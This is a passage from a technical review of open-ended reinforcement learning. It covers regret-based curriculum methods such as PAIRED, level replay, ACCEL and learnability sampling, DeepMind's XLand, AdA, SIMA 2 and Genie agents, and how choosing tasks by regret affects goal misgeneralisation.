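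Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to be able to efficiently assemble in advance all the data a system needs, because what the system should see next depends on what it has already learned. This is a more modest case against fixed data than the title of their paper suggests. They concede that a finite collection could in principle be enough, since any finished system will have learned from some finite total.

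### Choosing tasks by regret

Unsupervised environment design (UED) makes the choice of the next task a formal problem. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced the term. The developers supply an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls and the exit, and an automatic method sets them. Each setting, written θ, gives one level. If U(π, θ) is the discounted reward of policy π on level θ, then

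regret(π, θ) = U(best policy for θ, θ) − U(π, θ)

Suppose the method has to choose among three mazes.

| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C, with no route to the exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A method that maximises regret trains the agent on maze B. If practice raises the agent's score there to 0.85, the regret on B falls to 0.05 and the method switches to maze A. A method that minimises the agent's score picks maze C, where there is nothing to learn. Domain randomisation gives each maze a third of the practice, however well the agent does.

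Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot while an adversary pushed on its joints. When the adversary was rewarded for minimising the robot's score, removing the limits on the adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. The task remained feasible when the adversary maximised regret instead.

### The minimax-regret policy

Regret also provides a standard for judging the finished agent. A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

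minimax-regret policy = the π that minimises max over θ of regret(π, θ)

Consider again the maze with the painting and the window, where going straight to the right door earns 0.914 and looking first earns 0.878.

| Policy | Regret if the agent reads the painting correctly | Regret if it misreads the painting | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the painting | 0 | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| Look through the window first | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

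Of these two, minimax regret selects looking through the window. The average that Ghosh and colleagues use leads to the same choice when the agent reads 60% of new paintings correctly, but minimax regret can be used when nobody knows how often the agent will be wrong. Minimax regret can also be too cautious, since it would still select the window if the agent misread one painting in a million.

Dennis and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They assume that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and that the gap in reward between the two groups is larger than the range of rewards within either. Under these assumptions, if some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then a minimax-regret policy does too.

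### PAIRED

Computing regret requires the best possible score on each level, which developers usually don't know. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates that score with a second agent. The agent developers want to train is the protagonist, the second agent is the antagonist, and a third learner, the adversary, designs the levels. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.
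2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. RL adjusts the protagonist to reduce this regret, and adjusts the antagonist and the adversary to increase it.

If the antagonist's best score is 0.83 and the protagonist scores 0, 0 and 0.55, for a mean of 0.18, the estimated regret is 0.83 − 0.18 = 0.65. In an impossible maze both agents score 0, so the regret is 0 and the adversary gets no reward for building it.

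The adversary's reward also favours starting with easy mazes. Suppose the protagonist can't solve either of two mazes, and the antagonist gets out of one on the 20th move and the other on the 60th. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shorter maze produces a regret of 0.83 and the longer one 0.55. The adversary therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

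Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. All the methods did well when the test only changed the number of randomly placed obstacles, although agents trained against a score-minimising adversary were weaker in the denser layout. The differences were larger on two difficult mazes, Labyrinth and Maze. PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained against the score-minimising adversary. Agents trained by domain randomisation solved neither. Each percentage is rough because it comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

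PAIRED depends on having a good antagonist. If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it, PAIRED estimates a regret of zero and treats the maze as impossible. The adversary can also exploit accidental differences between the two agents. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that, in a car-racing game, the adversary often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

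### Prioritised level replay

It takes less compute to generate levels at random and keep the useful ones. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) does this with a list of the levels the agent has already played.

1. Before each run, the program decides at random whether to try a new level or replay one from the list.
2. The agent plays the level and learns from it.
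3. The program scores the level by how far the results differed from the agent's own predictions of its reward.
4. Levels with higher scores become more likely to come up for replay.

A level's score is the average size of the agent's prediction errors over the run, regardless of whether results were better or worse than predicted. The score should be low for levels the agent has mastered, where it correctly predicts success, and for levels far beyond its ability, where it correctly predicts failure. It should be highest at the limit of the agent's ability, where results vary.

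A score becomes out of date as the agent improves, so the program also favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a while. The chance of replaying a level is

P = (1 − ρ) × P(score) + ρ × P(staleness)

where ρ sets how much staleness counts. In the standard version, P(score) depends on the level's rank. With three levels and the simplest setting, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the highest-scoring level gets 55% of the replays, the next 27% and the last 18%. If the agent last played them 10, 30 and 60 runs ago, P(staleness) is 10%, 30% and 60%. With ρ = 0.1, the final chances are about 50%, 28% and 22%. In practice, according to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), this usually happens for a batch of levels in parallel.

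Replay significantly improved scores on new levels in 10 of Procgen's 16 games. Combined with a method that alters the images the agent sees during training, it raised test scores by 76% over standard RL. The agents trained on a fixed set of 200 levels per game, so replay's improvement came from the order in which they practised the levels and how often they practised each one. This is evidence that choosing levels well helps, but it is not evidence that endlessly generating new levels helps.

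The original method has no guarantee about worst-case regret. The 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues supplied one by treating level replay as a game between the agent and two teachers, one that generates levels and one that selects which to replay. Suppose the selecting teacher maximises regret and supplies a fraction p of the training, while the rest comes from random levels. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within

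2 × (highest possible score − lowest possible score) × (1 − p)

of the smallest that any policy can achieve. If scores run from 0 to 1 and half the training uses random levels, this margin is 1, so the result promises nothing. If 95% of the training uses replayed levels, the margin is 0.1, and at 100% it disappears.

Their robust version therefore lets the agent learn only from replayed levels. The agent still plays new random levels, but only to let the program score them. Although this throws away experience, the robust agents did better than the originals on unfamiliar mazes and on racing tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits.

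### ACCEL

Generating levels at random is inefficient when useful levels are rare. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds small edits to level replay. After the agent trains on a level with high estimated regret, ACCEL changes the level slightly, for example by adding a wall. It then estimates the agent's regret on the edited level and keeps that level if the estimate is high enough.

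A slightly altered version of a useful maze is likely to be useful too, and many small edits can produce a maze that random placement almost never would. This resembles evolution, with edits as mutations and selection based on regret. POET also evolves its environments, but it trains a population of specialist agents, whereas ACCEL trains a single agent for all the levels and needs only one desktop graphics processor.

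### What the guarantee covers

PAIRED, robust level replay and ACCEL share a guarantee. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner could do better by changing its strategy alone, the agent follows a minimax-regret policy. No other policy then has a smaller largest regret over the levels that the free parameters can produce. (For PAIRED, the antagonist and the adversary must also be playing the best joint strategy against the protagonist.)

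Such an equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many levels and policies, but training is not guaranteed to find it. The adversary may keep switching to levels the agent has neglected, while the agent forgets what it learned before.

The guarantee also requires the true regret. In a simple maze, a program can compute the best possible score by finding the shortest route, but there is usually no comparable method for a robot walking over rough ground. Practical versions of these methods therefore maximise an estimate of regret, and the agent is robust only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

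The most important condition for claim 4 is that the test tasks lie within the design space. If the free parameters are wall positions, the guarantee covers every arrangement of walls, including ones that training never produced. It doesn't cover ice, shifting walls or a new goal unless the designers made those adjustable. Labyrinth and Maze kept the familiar rules and goal, so PAIRED's success on them shows that an agent can cope with new and harder layouts.

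### Regret that practice can't reduce

The methods assume that where regret is high, the agent can still learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail. Its example is a T-shaped maze in which the goal is at the left or right end and the agent can't tell which. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and going the wrong way gives −1. The best the agent can do is choose at random, which gives 0 on average. A policy made for that particular maze would get 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long the agent practises.

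Suppose the training also includes ordinary mazes with rewards of up to 0.9. Their regret cannot exceed 0.9, so a method that maximises regret will keep choosing the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary mazes. The agent still satisfies minimax regret, because its largest regret is as small as possible.

Beukman and colleagues tested this in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some levels the agent could see which lever was correct, and the reward was 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. In the rest the answer was hidden, and the rewards were 10 and −10. Guessing earns about −9.7 on average, so the regret is 19.7, compared with at most 2 when the answer is visible. Robust level replay trained the agent almost entirely on the hidden-answer levels, and the agent failed even when it could see the answer.

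Their remedy, ReMiDi, first trains the agent on the levels with the highest regret. It then holds the agent's behaviour fixed in the situations that occur there and moves on to levels that the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones. With ReMiDi, the agent always pulled the correct lever when it could see which one was correct. In a walking task with four simulated robots, the four-legged "ant" scored −50 with robust replay and 257 with ReMiDi, and the other three also scored higher with ReMiDi.

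Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce the problem, and they note that it hasn't been serious in many earlier benchmarks. In one of their experiments, an agent that had trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels still solved many ordinary mazes. They suggest that inaccurate estimates of regret may have hidden the problem, in which case better estimates could make it more common. Their method also requires information about which situations can arise in which levels, and developers often can't work this out.

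### Estimates that favour solved levels

The quality of the estimates is a more immediate concern. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two common estimates. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which a run went better than the agent had predicted. MaxMC is the agent's highest score so far on the level minus its current prediction, averaged over the run.

MaxMC can go wrong when the agent can't tell which level it is in. Suppose all mazes look alike to an agent, and it predicts a score of 0.7 throughout each. On a maze it always solves with a score of 0.9, MaxMC gives 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, although the true regret is zero. On a solvable maze it has never solved, MaxMC gives 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, although the true regret is 0.9. The program would therefore send the agent back to the maze it has mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor predictions of this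 kind are the main cause of the trouble.

They tested the estimates in JaxNav, a simulated world in which a wheeled robot finds its way using laser range readings. They propose measuring a level's learnability as

learnability = p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of attempts that the agent completes. A level it never solves has a learnability of 0 × 1 = 0, one it solves half the time has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one it always solves has 1 × 0 = 0. The factor p is the chance of a successful run to learn from, and 1 − p is how much room the agent has to improve.

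Across 2,500 levels spread evenly over the range of success rates, MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the estimates track the success rate, but the better evidence is in the levels the methods stored for replay.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
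|---|---|---|---|
| Level replay, positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| Level replay, MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Chosen for learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the levels that replay and ACCEL selected were hardly more useful than random ones. The agent could already solve most of the selected levels.

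### Choosing for learnability, and the comparison with random levels

Rutherford and colleagues built a simple alternative, Sampling For Learnability (SFL). At regular intervals, the agent attempts several thousand random levels without learning from them, and the program keeps the levels with the highest p(1 − p) for training, where p is the agent's success rate on a level.

The comparison used 10,000 randomly generated, solvable levels. Each agent was tested on all of them, then retested on the ones where it did worst, because some levels would otherwise count as hard only through bad luck. With a single robot in JaxNav, all the methods had similar average scores, but SFL did better on the hardest levels. With several robots, SFL beat domain randomisation, but level replay and ACCEL did not. SFL also did best in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with varied rules. In ordinary grid mazes, most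 methods did about equally well on the hand-designed tests, and SFL did best on the worst cases.

Domain randomisation therefore looks much stronger here than it did in 2020, when agents trained that way solved neither Labyrinth nor Maze. This may be partly because Rutherford and colleagues chose the general RL settings to suit domain randomisation and used them for every method. That may have put level replay and ACCEL at a disadvantage, although SFL used the same settings and still performed best. Domain randomisation was also the fastest, taking about 42 minutes for a run with a single robot, compared with 46 for SFL, 84 for robust level replay and 98 for a robust version of ACCEL.

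Selecting levels by regret worked well when the researchers could measure regret closely. In single-robot JaxNav, they scored solvable levels by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, which is close to the true regret there, and this performed as well as SFL. The same score did badly when the selection included impossible levels, because the agent always fails those and they therefore get the highest score. Existing methods seem to be weak in this setting because of how they estimate regret, so the result doesn't count against Dennis and colleagues' basic idea of selecting levels by regret.

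Learnability has a flaw too, because it can't distinguish an agent that is partway through learning from one that is relying on luck. An agent that guesses at random in the T-maze succeeds half the time, so p(1 − p) gives that maze the highest possible score although there is nothing left to learn. SFL also currently needs tasks with a clear success or failure, and random sampling may not find enough useful levels in a very large design space.

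PAIRED's estimate of regret is closely related to learnability. Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist each solve a level with probability p, a success scores 1 and a failure 0, and the antagonist gets two attempts. The antagonist's best score averages 1 − (1 − p)², and subtracting the protagonist's average of p leaves p(1 − p), which is the level's learnability. PAIRED can therefore reward the adversary for levels that the agents solve only some of the time, even when neither agent is better than the other.

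### Novelty and harder levels

Regret and learnability both measure how an agent performs on a level, not whether the level offers a new kind of experience. Two mazes may both have a regret of 0.6 even though one consists of familiar corridors and the other of open halls that the agent has never crossed. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) proposes a method, CENIE, that takes this difference into account. It fits a statistical model to the situations the agent has experienced and the actions it took in them, and counts a level as novel if playing it produces situation-action pairs that are unlikely under the model. Training then favours levels that score well on both novelty and regret.

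CENIE comes closer to Hughes and colleagues' definition, which requires novelty as well as learnability. But the novelty is limited to the design space, because the program can only choose among levels that the free parameters allow. If every maze has the same rules, CENIE can lead the agent to explore a wider range of layouts but can't introduce a new rule.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a regret estimate called Maximised Negative Advantage, which measures results that are worse than the agent expected. Positive value loss counts only results that are better than expected, but they point out that a challenging level is more likely to go worse than expected. If an agent predicts a score of 0.7 and then gets 0.2, positive value loss can miss the level entirely.

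Mead and colleagues also changed how the level generator learns. When a generator gets only one reward for a finished level, it is hard to work out which of its many choices made the level useful, and this becomes harder as levels grow. Their method, DEGen, gives the generator more frequent feedback. They report that the new estimate outperforms earlier ones and that combining it with DEGen consistently beats existing methods, with the clearest advantage in larger environments. Larger environments matter for claim 4 because SFL relies on random sampling, which is least likely to find useful levels there.

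## Results on unseen worlds and games

PAIRED, level replay and ACCEL mostly generated new layouts for a game whose rules and goal stayed the same. Claim 4 is broader, because an unseen task may also have a goal the agent has never pursued. Since 2021, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind has tested agents on these harder tasks, first in a simulated world with generated games, and later in commercial video games and in worlds generated by a neural network.

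### How XLand builds a task

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in XLand, a 3D world with simulated physics. Each XLand task has three parts.

- The world consists of floors at different heights, the ramps between them, and the starting positions of players and objects. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or a player for three.
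- The game gives each player a goal.
- The co-players are the policies that control the other one or two players.

A goal is a combination of simple statements that are true or false at any moment (predicates), such as "I am holding a purple sphere" or "the opponent can see me". The designers join predicates with "and" to make an option, and join options with "or" to make a goal:

(I hold a purple sphere and am near a yellow sphere) or (I am near a yellow sphere and see an opponent who isn't holding it)

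A player earns one point for every time step at which its goal is true. A run lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so no score can exceed 900. Players see their own goal but not their score or anyone else's goal, so an agent has to judge from the picture whether it has succeeded.

Familiar games are easy to write in this language. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is not to be seen. With about 200 predicates, and goals that each have three options of three predicates, there are more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

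### Filtering tasks by the agent's scores

Many randomly generated XLand tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. To filter them out, the agent tries each proposed task ten times, and so does a control player that moves at random. With thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give as examples, a task enters training only if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent never scores more than 450.
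2. The agent beats the random player by more than 2 points every time.
3. The random player averages less than 5 points.

The scores in this table are invented.

| Task | Random player's average | Agent's scores | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near a sphere that starts beside the agent | 300 | 880 to 895 | No, too easy |
| Reach an object two floors up without ramps | 0 | 0 every time | No, too hard |
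| Carry a cube through a maze to the orange floor | 1 | 40 to 310 | Yes |

Unlike the regret-based methods, this filter doesn't need an estimate of the best possible score. But it keeps a task out of training as long as the agent scores nothing on it, even if the agent could learn the task with practice. The agent has to work up to such tasks through easier ones.

Thresholds that help a beginner may hold back a better agent. Stooke and colleagues therefore trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. When one agent did at least as well as another on every measure and better on at least one, a copy of the better agent with slightly altered thresholds replaced the weaker one. From the third generation of agents on, the selected tasks had stronger co-players, more competitive games and fewer alternative ways to score, although nobody had programmed the filter to select for these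 features.

### Five generations of agents

Stooke and colleagues trained five such populations, one after another. Each new generation first imitated the previous generation's best agent, then learned from its own experience. The pool of co-players initially contained only a player that never moved and one that moved at random. The best agent from each generation then joined the pool, so each generation trained with more varied co-players than the last.

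In the first two generations, an agent earned reward for making its goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. This encouraged exploration, whereas under the ordinary reward, an agent that has reached its goal by chance risks losing points if it touches anything else.

After that, the agents trained on the ordinary reward. To check whether this staged approach helped, the researchers kept training the fourth generation and compared it with the fifth. The fifth did better after the same amount of training.

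### Scoring some reward and playing well

Stooke and colleagues trained the final agent on about 700,000 games, then tested it zero-shot on 11,746 tasks, which combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven co-players each. The agent earned some reward in 95% of them. The researchers examined the rest and concluded that no human could have scored either. Most required the agent to make an unwilling co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. They therefore claim that the agent scored in every task that a human could solve.

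The claim is weaker than it sounds, because one point out of 900 is enough to satisfy it. An agent can score by throwing objects around until a cube happens to land near a sphere, which doesn't show that it can play the game.

Stooke and colleagues expressed the agent's score on each game as a percentage of the best score that a set of trained agents could achieve, then ranked the games by this percentage. A 10th-percentile score of 23% means that the agent got 23% or less of that best score on a tenth of the games.

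| Agent | Tasks with some reward | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Best of generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The second-generation agent already scored something on nearly every task, but it played many games badly. Three more generations raised the share of tasks where the agent scored anything by only 4 points, but more than tripled the 10th percentile. The median exceeds 100% because scores are relative to what other agents achieved, which can be lower than the best possible score. For the same reason, these figures can't show whether the agent played worse than humans.

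### What the filter contributed

When the researchers removed the filter, so that the agent trained on tasks drawn without regard to its ability, the 10th-percentile score fell by about 65%, the largest loss in their tests. Training without the evolving population lowered the score by about 20%, and using a simpler network lowered it by roughly another 30%. Early in training, agents with neither the filter nor the unusual reward learned nothing useful.

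Task selection therefore made far more difference in XLand than in the tests by Rutherford and colleagues, where random levels were often nearly as good as selected ones. This is probably because XLand's task space is larger, so a random combination of game, world and co-player is less likely to be worth practising than a random maze.

This is good evidence for choosing tasks according to the agent's progress. It is weaker evidence for generating tasks without end, because the agents trained without the filter had the same practically unlimited supply. Testing that part of claim 4 would have required comparing the full method with one that selected from a fixed list of, say, 10,000 games.

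### Failures and fine-tuning

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 test tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the generator would normally produce. The agent played recognisable versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had never seen in training. In one task, it had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp, a situation the training generator never produced. After throwing several objects around, it got a slab to rest against the upper floor, froze the slab and climbed up.

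The researchers point out that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may simply have learned to move things around when stuck. It failed on other tasks that required several ramps.

In another task, a chasm separated the agent from its target. The agent could have built a bridge, but it fell in and couldn't get out. No training world had contained a place that was impossible to leave, so the agent had never needed to avoid one.

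The agent also failed to lead a co-player onto a particular floor, even though the co-player followed it everywhere. The agent didn't know the co-player's goal and never experimented to find out how the co-player would react. The claim about humanly solvable tasks therefore holds for the generated test set but not for all the hand-written tasks.

The agent learned some of these tasks quickly with more training. Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned it on each of several handwritten tasks for 100 million steps, which took about half an hour on their hardware. They compared the fine-tuned agent with the agent before fine-tuning and with a new agent trained for the same half-hour.

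| Agent | Average share of the 900-point maximum |
|---|---|
| New agent, trained for 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| XLand agent, fine-tuned for 100 million steps | 77% |

The new agent scored nothing on most of the tasks. The fine-tuned agent learned to lead the co-player to the right floor. Stooke and colleagues report an average improvement of 340% from fine-tuning, but the overall score only doubled. The 340% is probably an average of the percentage gains on each task, which are very high for tasks where the agent started near zero.

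Broad training thus gave the agent a good starting point even on tasks it failed zero-shot. This supports a weaker version of claim 4, that open-ended training makes new tasks quicker to learn.

### Learning within a few attempts

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, was built for this kind of quick learning. It gets several attempts at the same new task and can use what it learned in earlier ones. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares AdA with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks that AdA had not trained on. Both improved with repeated attempts. On most tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few attempts.

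The comparison between AdA and people measures learning speed better than skill. One version divides each group's scores by that group's own maximum, to allow for systematic differences between the two. This makes the learning curves easier to compare but hides which group played better.

This is closer to the continual learning that Sutton and Javed want than zero-shot play is, but AdA trained in XLand2, where the novelty eventually levelled off.

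### SIMA 2 in games it had not played

The XLand agent and AdA learned from simulated experience in one kind of world. SIMA 2 (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) starts instead from Flash-Lite, a small version of the language model Gemini. The agent sees the game's screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, so it can attempt almost any computer game without special preparation.

Most of SIMA 2's training data are recordings of people playing ten games and research environments, with written instructions that match what the players did. It then trained with RL on tasks whose success a program could check. In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players.

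The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games held out of training. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, and the other was Minecraft, using 50 tasks from the MineDojo set. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both. It completed 26 of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task at least some of the time, while SIMA 1 completed two. The team describe SIMA 2 as "still far from perfect" in these games.

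For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft, gave them written instructions on the controls, and counted only their first attempts. These players succeeded on about 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing these games for the first time.

The team compared SIMA 2 with people on first attempts only, because a human player works out the game within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 has only a short memory of what it has done, so it can't learn during play in the same way. First attempts are the fair comparison for a zero-shot agent, but they understate how well people soon play. Time limits also lowered the human scores. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly. For this reason, the team warn against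 reading too much into the comparison.

The two games were also new in different ways. Gemini's training data included a great deal about Minecraft, so its terms and appearance were familiar to the model even though it had never played the game. ASKA was more recent and less well known, but its basic activities, such as gathering wood, crafting tools and fighting, also appear in several of the training games.

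General knowledge alone was not enough. Without the game training, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. Practice in those environments therefore gave SIMA 2 skills that it could use in an unseen one. However, people chose the environments and recorded most of the data, so this result supports varied training but does not show that the variety has to be endless.

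The training also reduced performance outside games. SIMA 2 scored 15.4% lower than the original Gemini model on competition mathematics, 19.5% lower on difficult science questions and 8.4% lower on programming. These losses are large enough to matter if the same agent has to both play and reason, though the team call them modest.

### Practice without human players

SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without recordings of people. The team's self-improvement loop has three steps.

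1. A Gemini model looks at the current situation and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, and the agent trains on its own scored attempts.

The model that proposes tasks can also identify weak skills and propose more tasks to practise them. This is open-ended training as described so far, except that a language model replaces the filter and the generator.

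The team first tried the loop on a fixed list of tasks in ASKA. At the start, SIMA 2 reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed all of them and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game.

The agent was scored on the tasks it had practised, so these scores show that it learned but not that it generalised. The same Gemini model supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so the agent may have learned behaviour that this model in particular rates highly. The team had adjusted the scoring to match human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

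In a second experiment, Gemini proposed the tasks. Once the agent had trained on them, a person gave it a series of instructions for advancing through the game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence because progress in the game doesn't depend on Gemini's assessment of a video.

### Worlds generated by a neural network

Even with endless tasks, an agent in ASKA is limited to one game. A neural network that has learned a world model could remove this limit. It predicts what the screen will show after each action, so it can produce a playable world without anyone programming the rules. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates such worlds from a text description.

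The SIMA Team used Genie 3 to make two groups of photorealistic worlds, urban and natural. SIMA 2 practised in the urban worlds, for example by finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. SIMA 2 had not practised in the natural worlds, but its scores also rose on most of the test tasks there, such as finding a red mushroom.

This result is the closest of these to a direct test of claim 4. The agent practised in generated worlds, without human demonstrations, and improved in worlds of a different kind. But the tasks mainly involved navigating to a target, Gemini again supplied the scores, and the same network generated both groups of worlds. The team call the result a preliminary example.

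The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that agents in Genie 3 also have a limited range of actions, that interactions last only a few minutes, and that simulations with several agents aren't yet reliable. Genie 3 would therefore be a poor place to train agents to play with unfamiliar co-players, the subject of claim 5.

Genie 4, which DeepMind released to a small group of testers on 27 October 2026, has better physics and more natural human characters. Users can change a running world, for example by adding a person or altering the weather. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* quotes DeepMind as saying that such simulations can help with "developing training environments for robots and agents". The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* adds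 that DeepMind names SIMA as one system that could train there. These statements describe intended uses of the model rather than results from agents trained in it.

A Genie 4 scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. That would be enough for an XLand game, but SIMA 2 needed up to an hour to build its shelter in ASKA. SMARTmania's *Genie 4* reports DeepMind's warning that details and objects can drift in long simulations, after several complex edits or as the user moves around. If drift sometimes makes a key disappear when an agent looks away, the agent may wrongly learn that remembering where it left the key is pointless.

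### Whether the goal carries over

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether choosing training levels by regret prevents goal misgeneralisation like that of the CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin.

In the simplest example from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In almost all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well as "go to the cheese". Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which they call distinguishing levels, can teach the mouse the difference.

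Suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing, meaning the cheese is not in the corner, and the mouse always runs to the corner. It loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes, which lowers its average by at most 0.01. Real training never finds a perfect policy. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best average, it can stop at one that always runs to the corner. That policy could fail completely in new mazes where the cheese is never in the corner.

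The largest regret, by contrast, does not depend on how rare distinguishing mazes are. If the best score in such a maze is 0.9 and the mouse gets nothing, its regret is 0.9. A method that looks for high regret will keep presenting these mazes until the mouse goes for the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be how far the trained policy may fall short of the best one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and

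α ≤ ε

then a policy can count as good enough in training while it pursues the wrong goal in every new level. By contrast, if the largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, the policy's average score on new levels is within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels. The second result assumes that the agent can see the whole level, though a weaker version holds when it can't.

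The experiments compared domain randomisation with robust level replay and ACCEL in three grid worlds. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The table shows roughly how large the share had to be before domain randomisation taught the intended goal.

| Game | Typical training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
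| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

In the last game, the mouse uses keys to open chests. An agent that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it can use.

Altering 2% of levels, which helped so much in CoinRun, would therefore not always be enough. But with level replay or ACCEL, 1% was enough in the first game. Distinguishing levels produced high regret, so the agents saw them much more often than by chance.

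Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured average reward in distinguishing levels, so their results don't show how often an agent pursued the intended goal. Agents trained with domain randomisation earned little of the true reward in these levels, but they were still competent, because they would have earned a lot if the reward had been for reaching the corner or the dish. The researchers also tested agents with the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze. Agents trained with stronger methods, or with more distinguishing levels, coped with more of the positions, so an agent can learn the intended goal for some parts of a maze and not for others.

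The regret methods failed in two situations. When distinguishing levels were too rare, level replay seldom or never found one to repeat. ACCEL's edits in the main experiments couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could, ACCEL taught the intended goal even when the original supply contained no distinguishing levels.

The other failure, in keys and chests, came from estimating regret. ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated the best possible score from the agent's best result. A level with few chests rarely produces a high score by chance, so the estimate was too low and ACCEL skipped the levels the agent needed. ACCEL worked in all three games when it used the true best score, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. A program can calculate that score in these small worlds.

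This is encouraging for claim 4, but it depends on the reward being correct in unusual levels, which is easy to ensure when the goal is cheese in a maze. In SIMA 2's loop, a Gemini model judges success from a video, and it might make the same mistake as the agent and give a full score for reaching the place where the goal usually is.

To guard against confusion between goals, XLand gives the agent an explicit goal that changes from task to task. In 500 simple tasks, Stooke and colleagues switched the goal mid-run, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as if it had started afresh with the new goal. An agent that has pursued thousands of goals in the same worlds can't rely on one habit, such as running to a corner. But this protects only against confusion between goals that XLand's language of predicates can express.

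### Shared physics and building blocks

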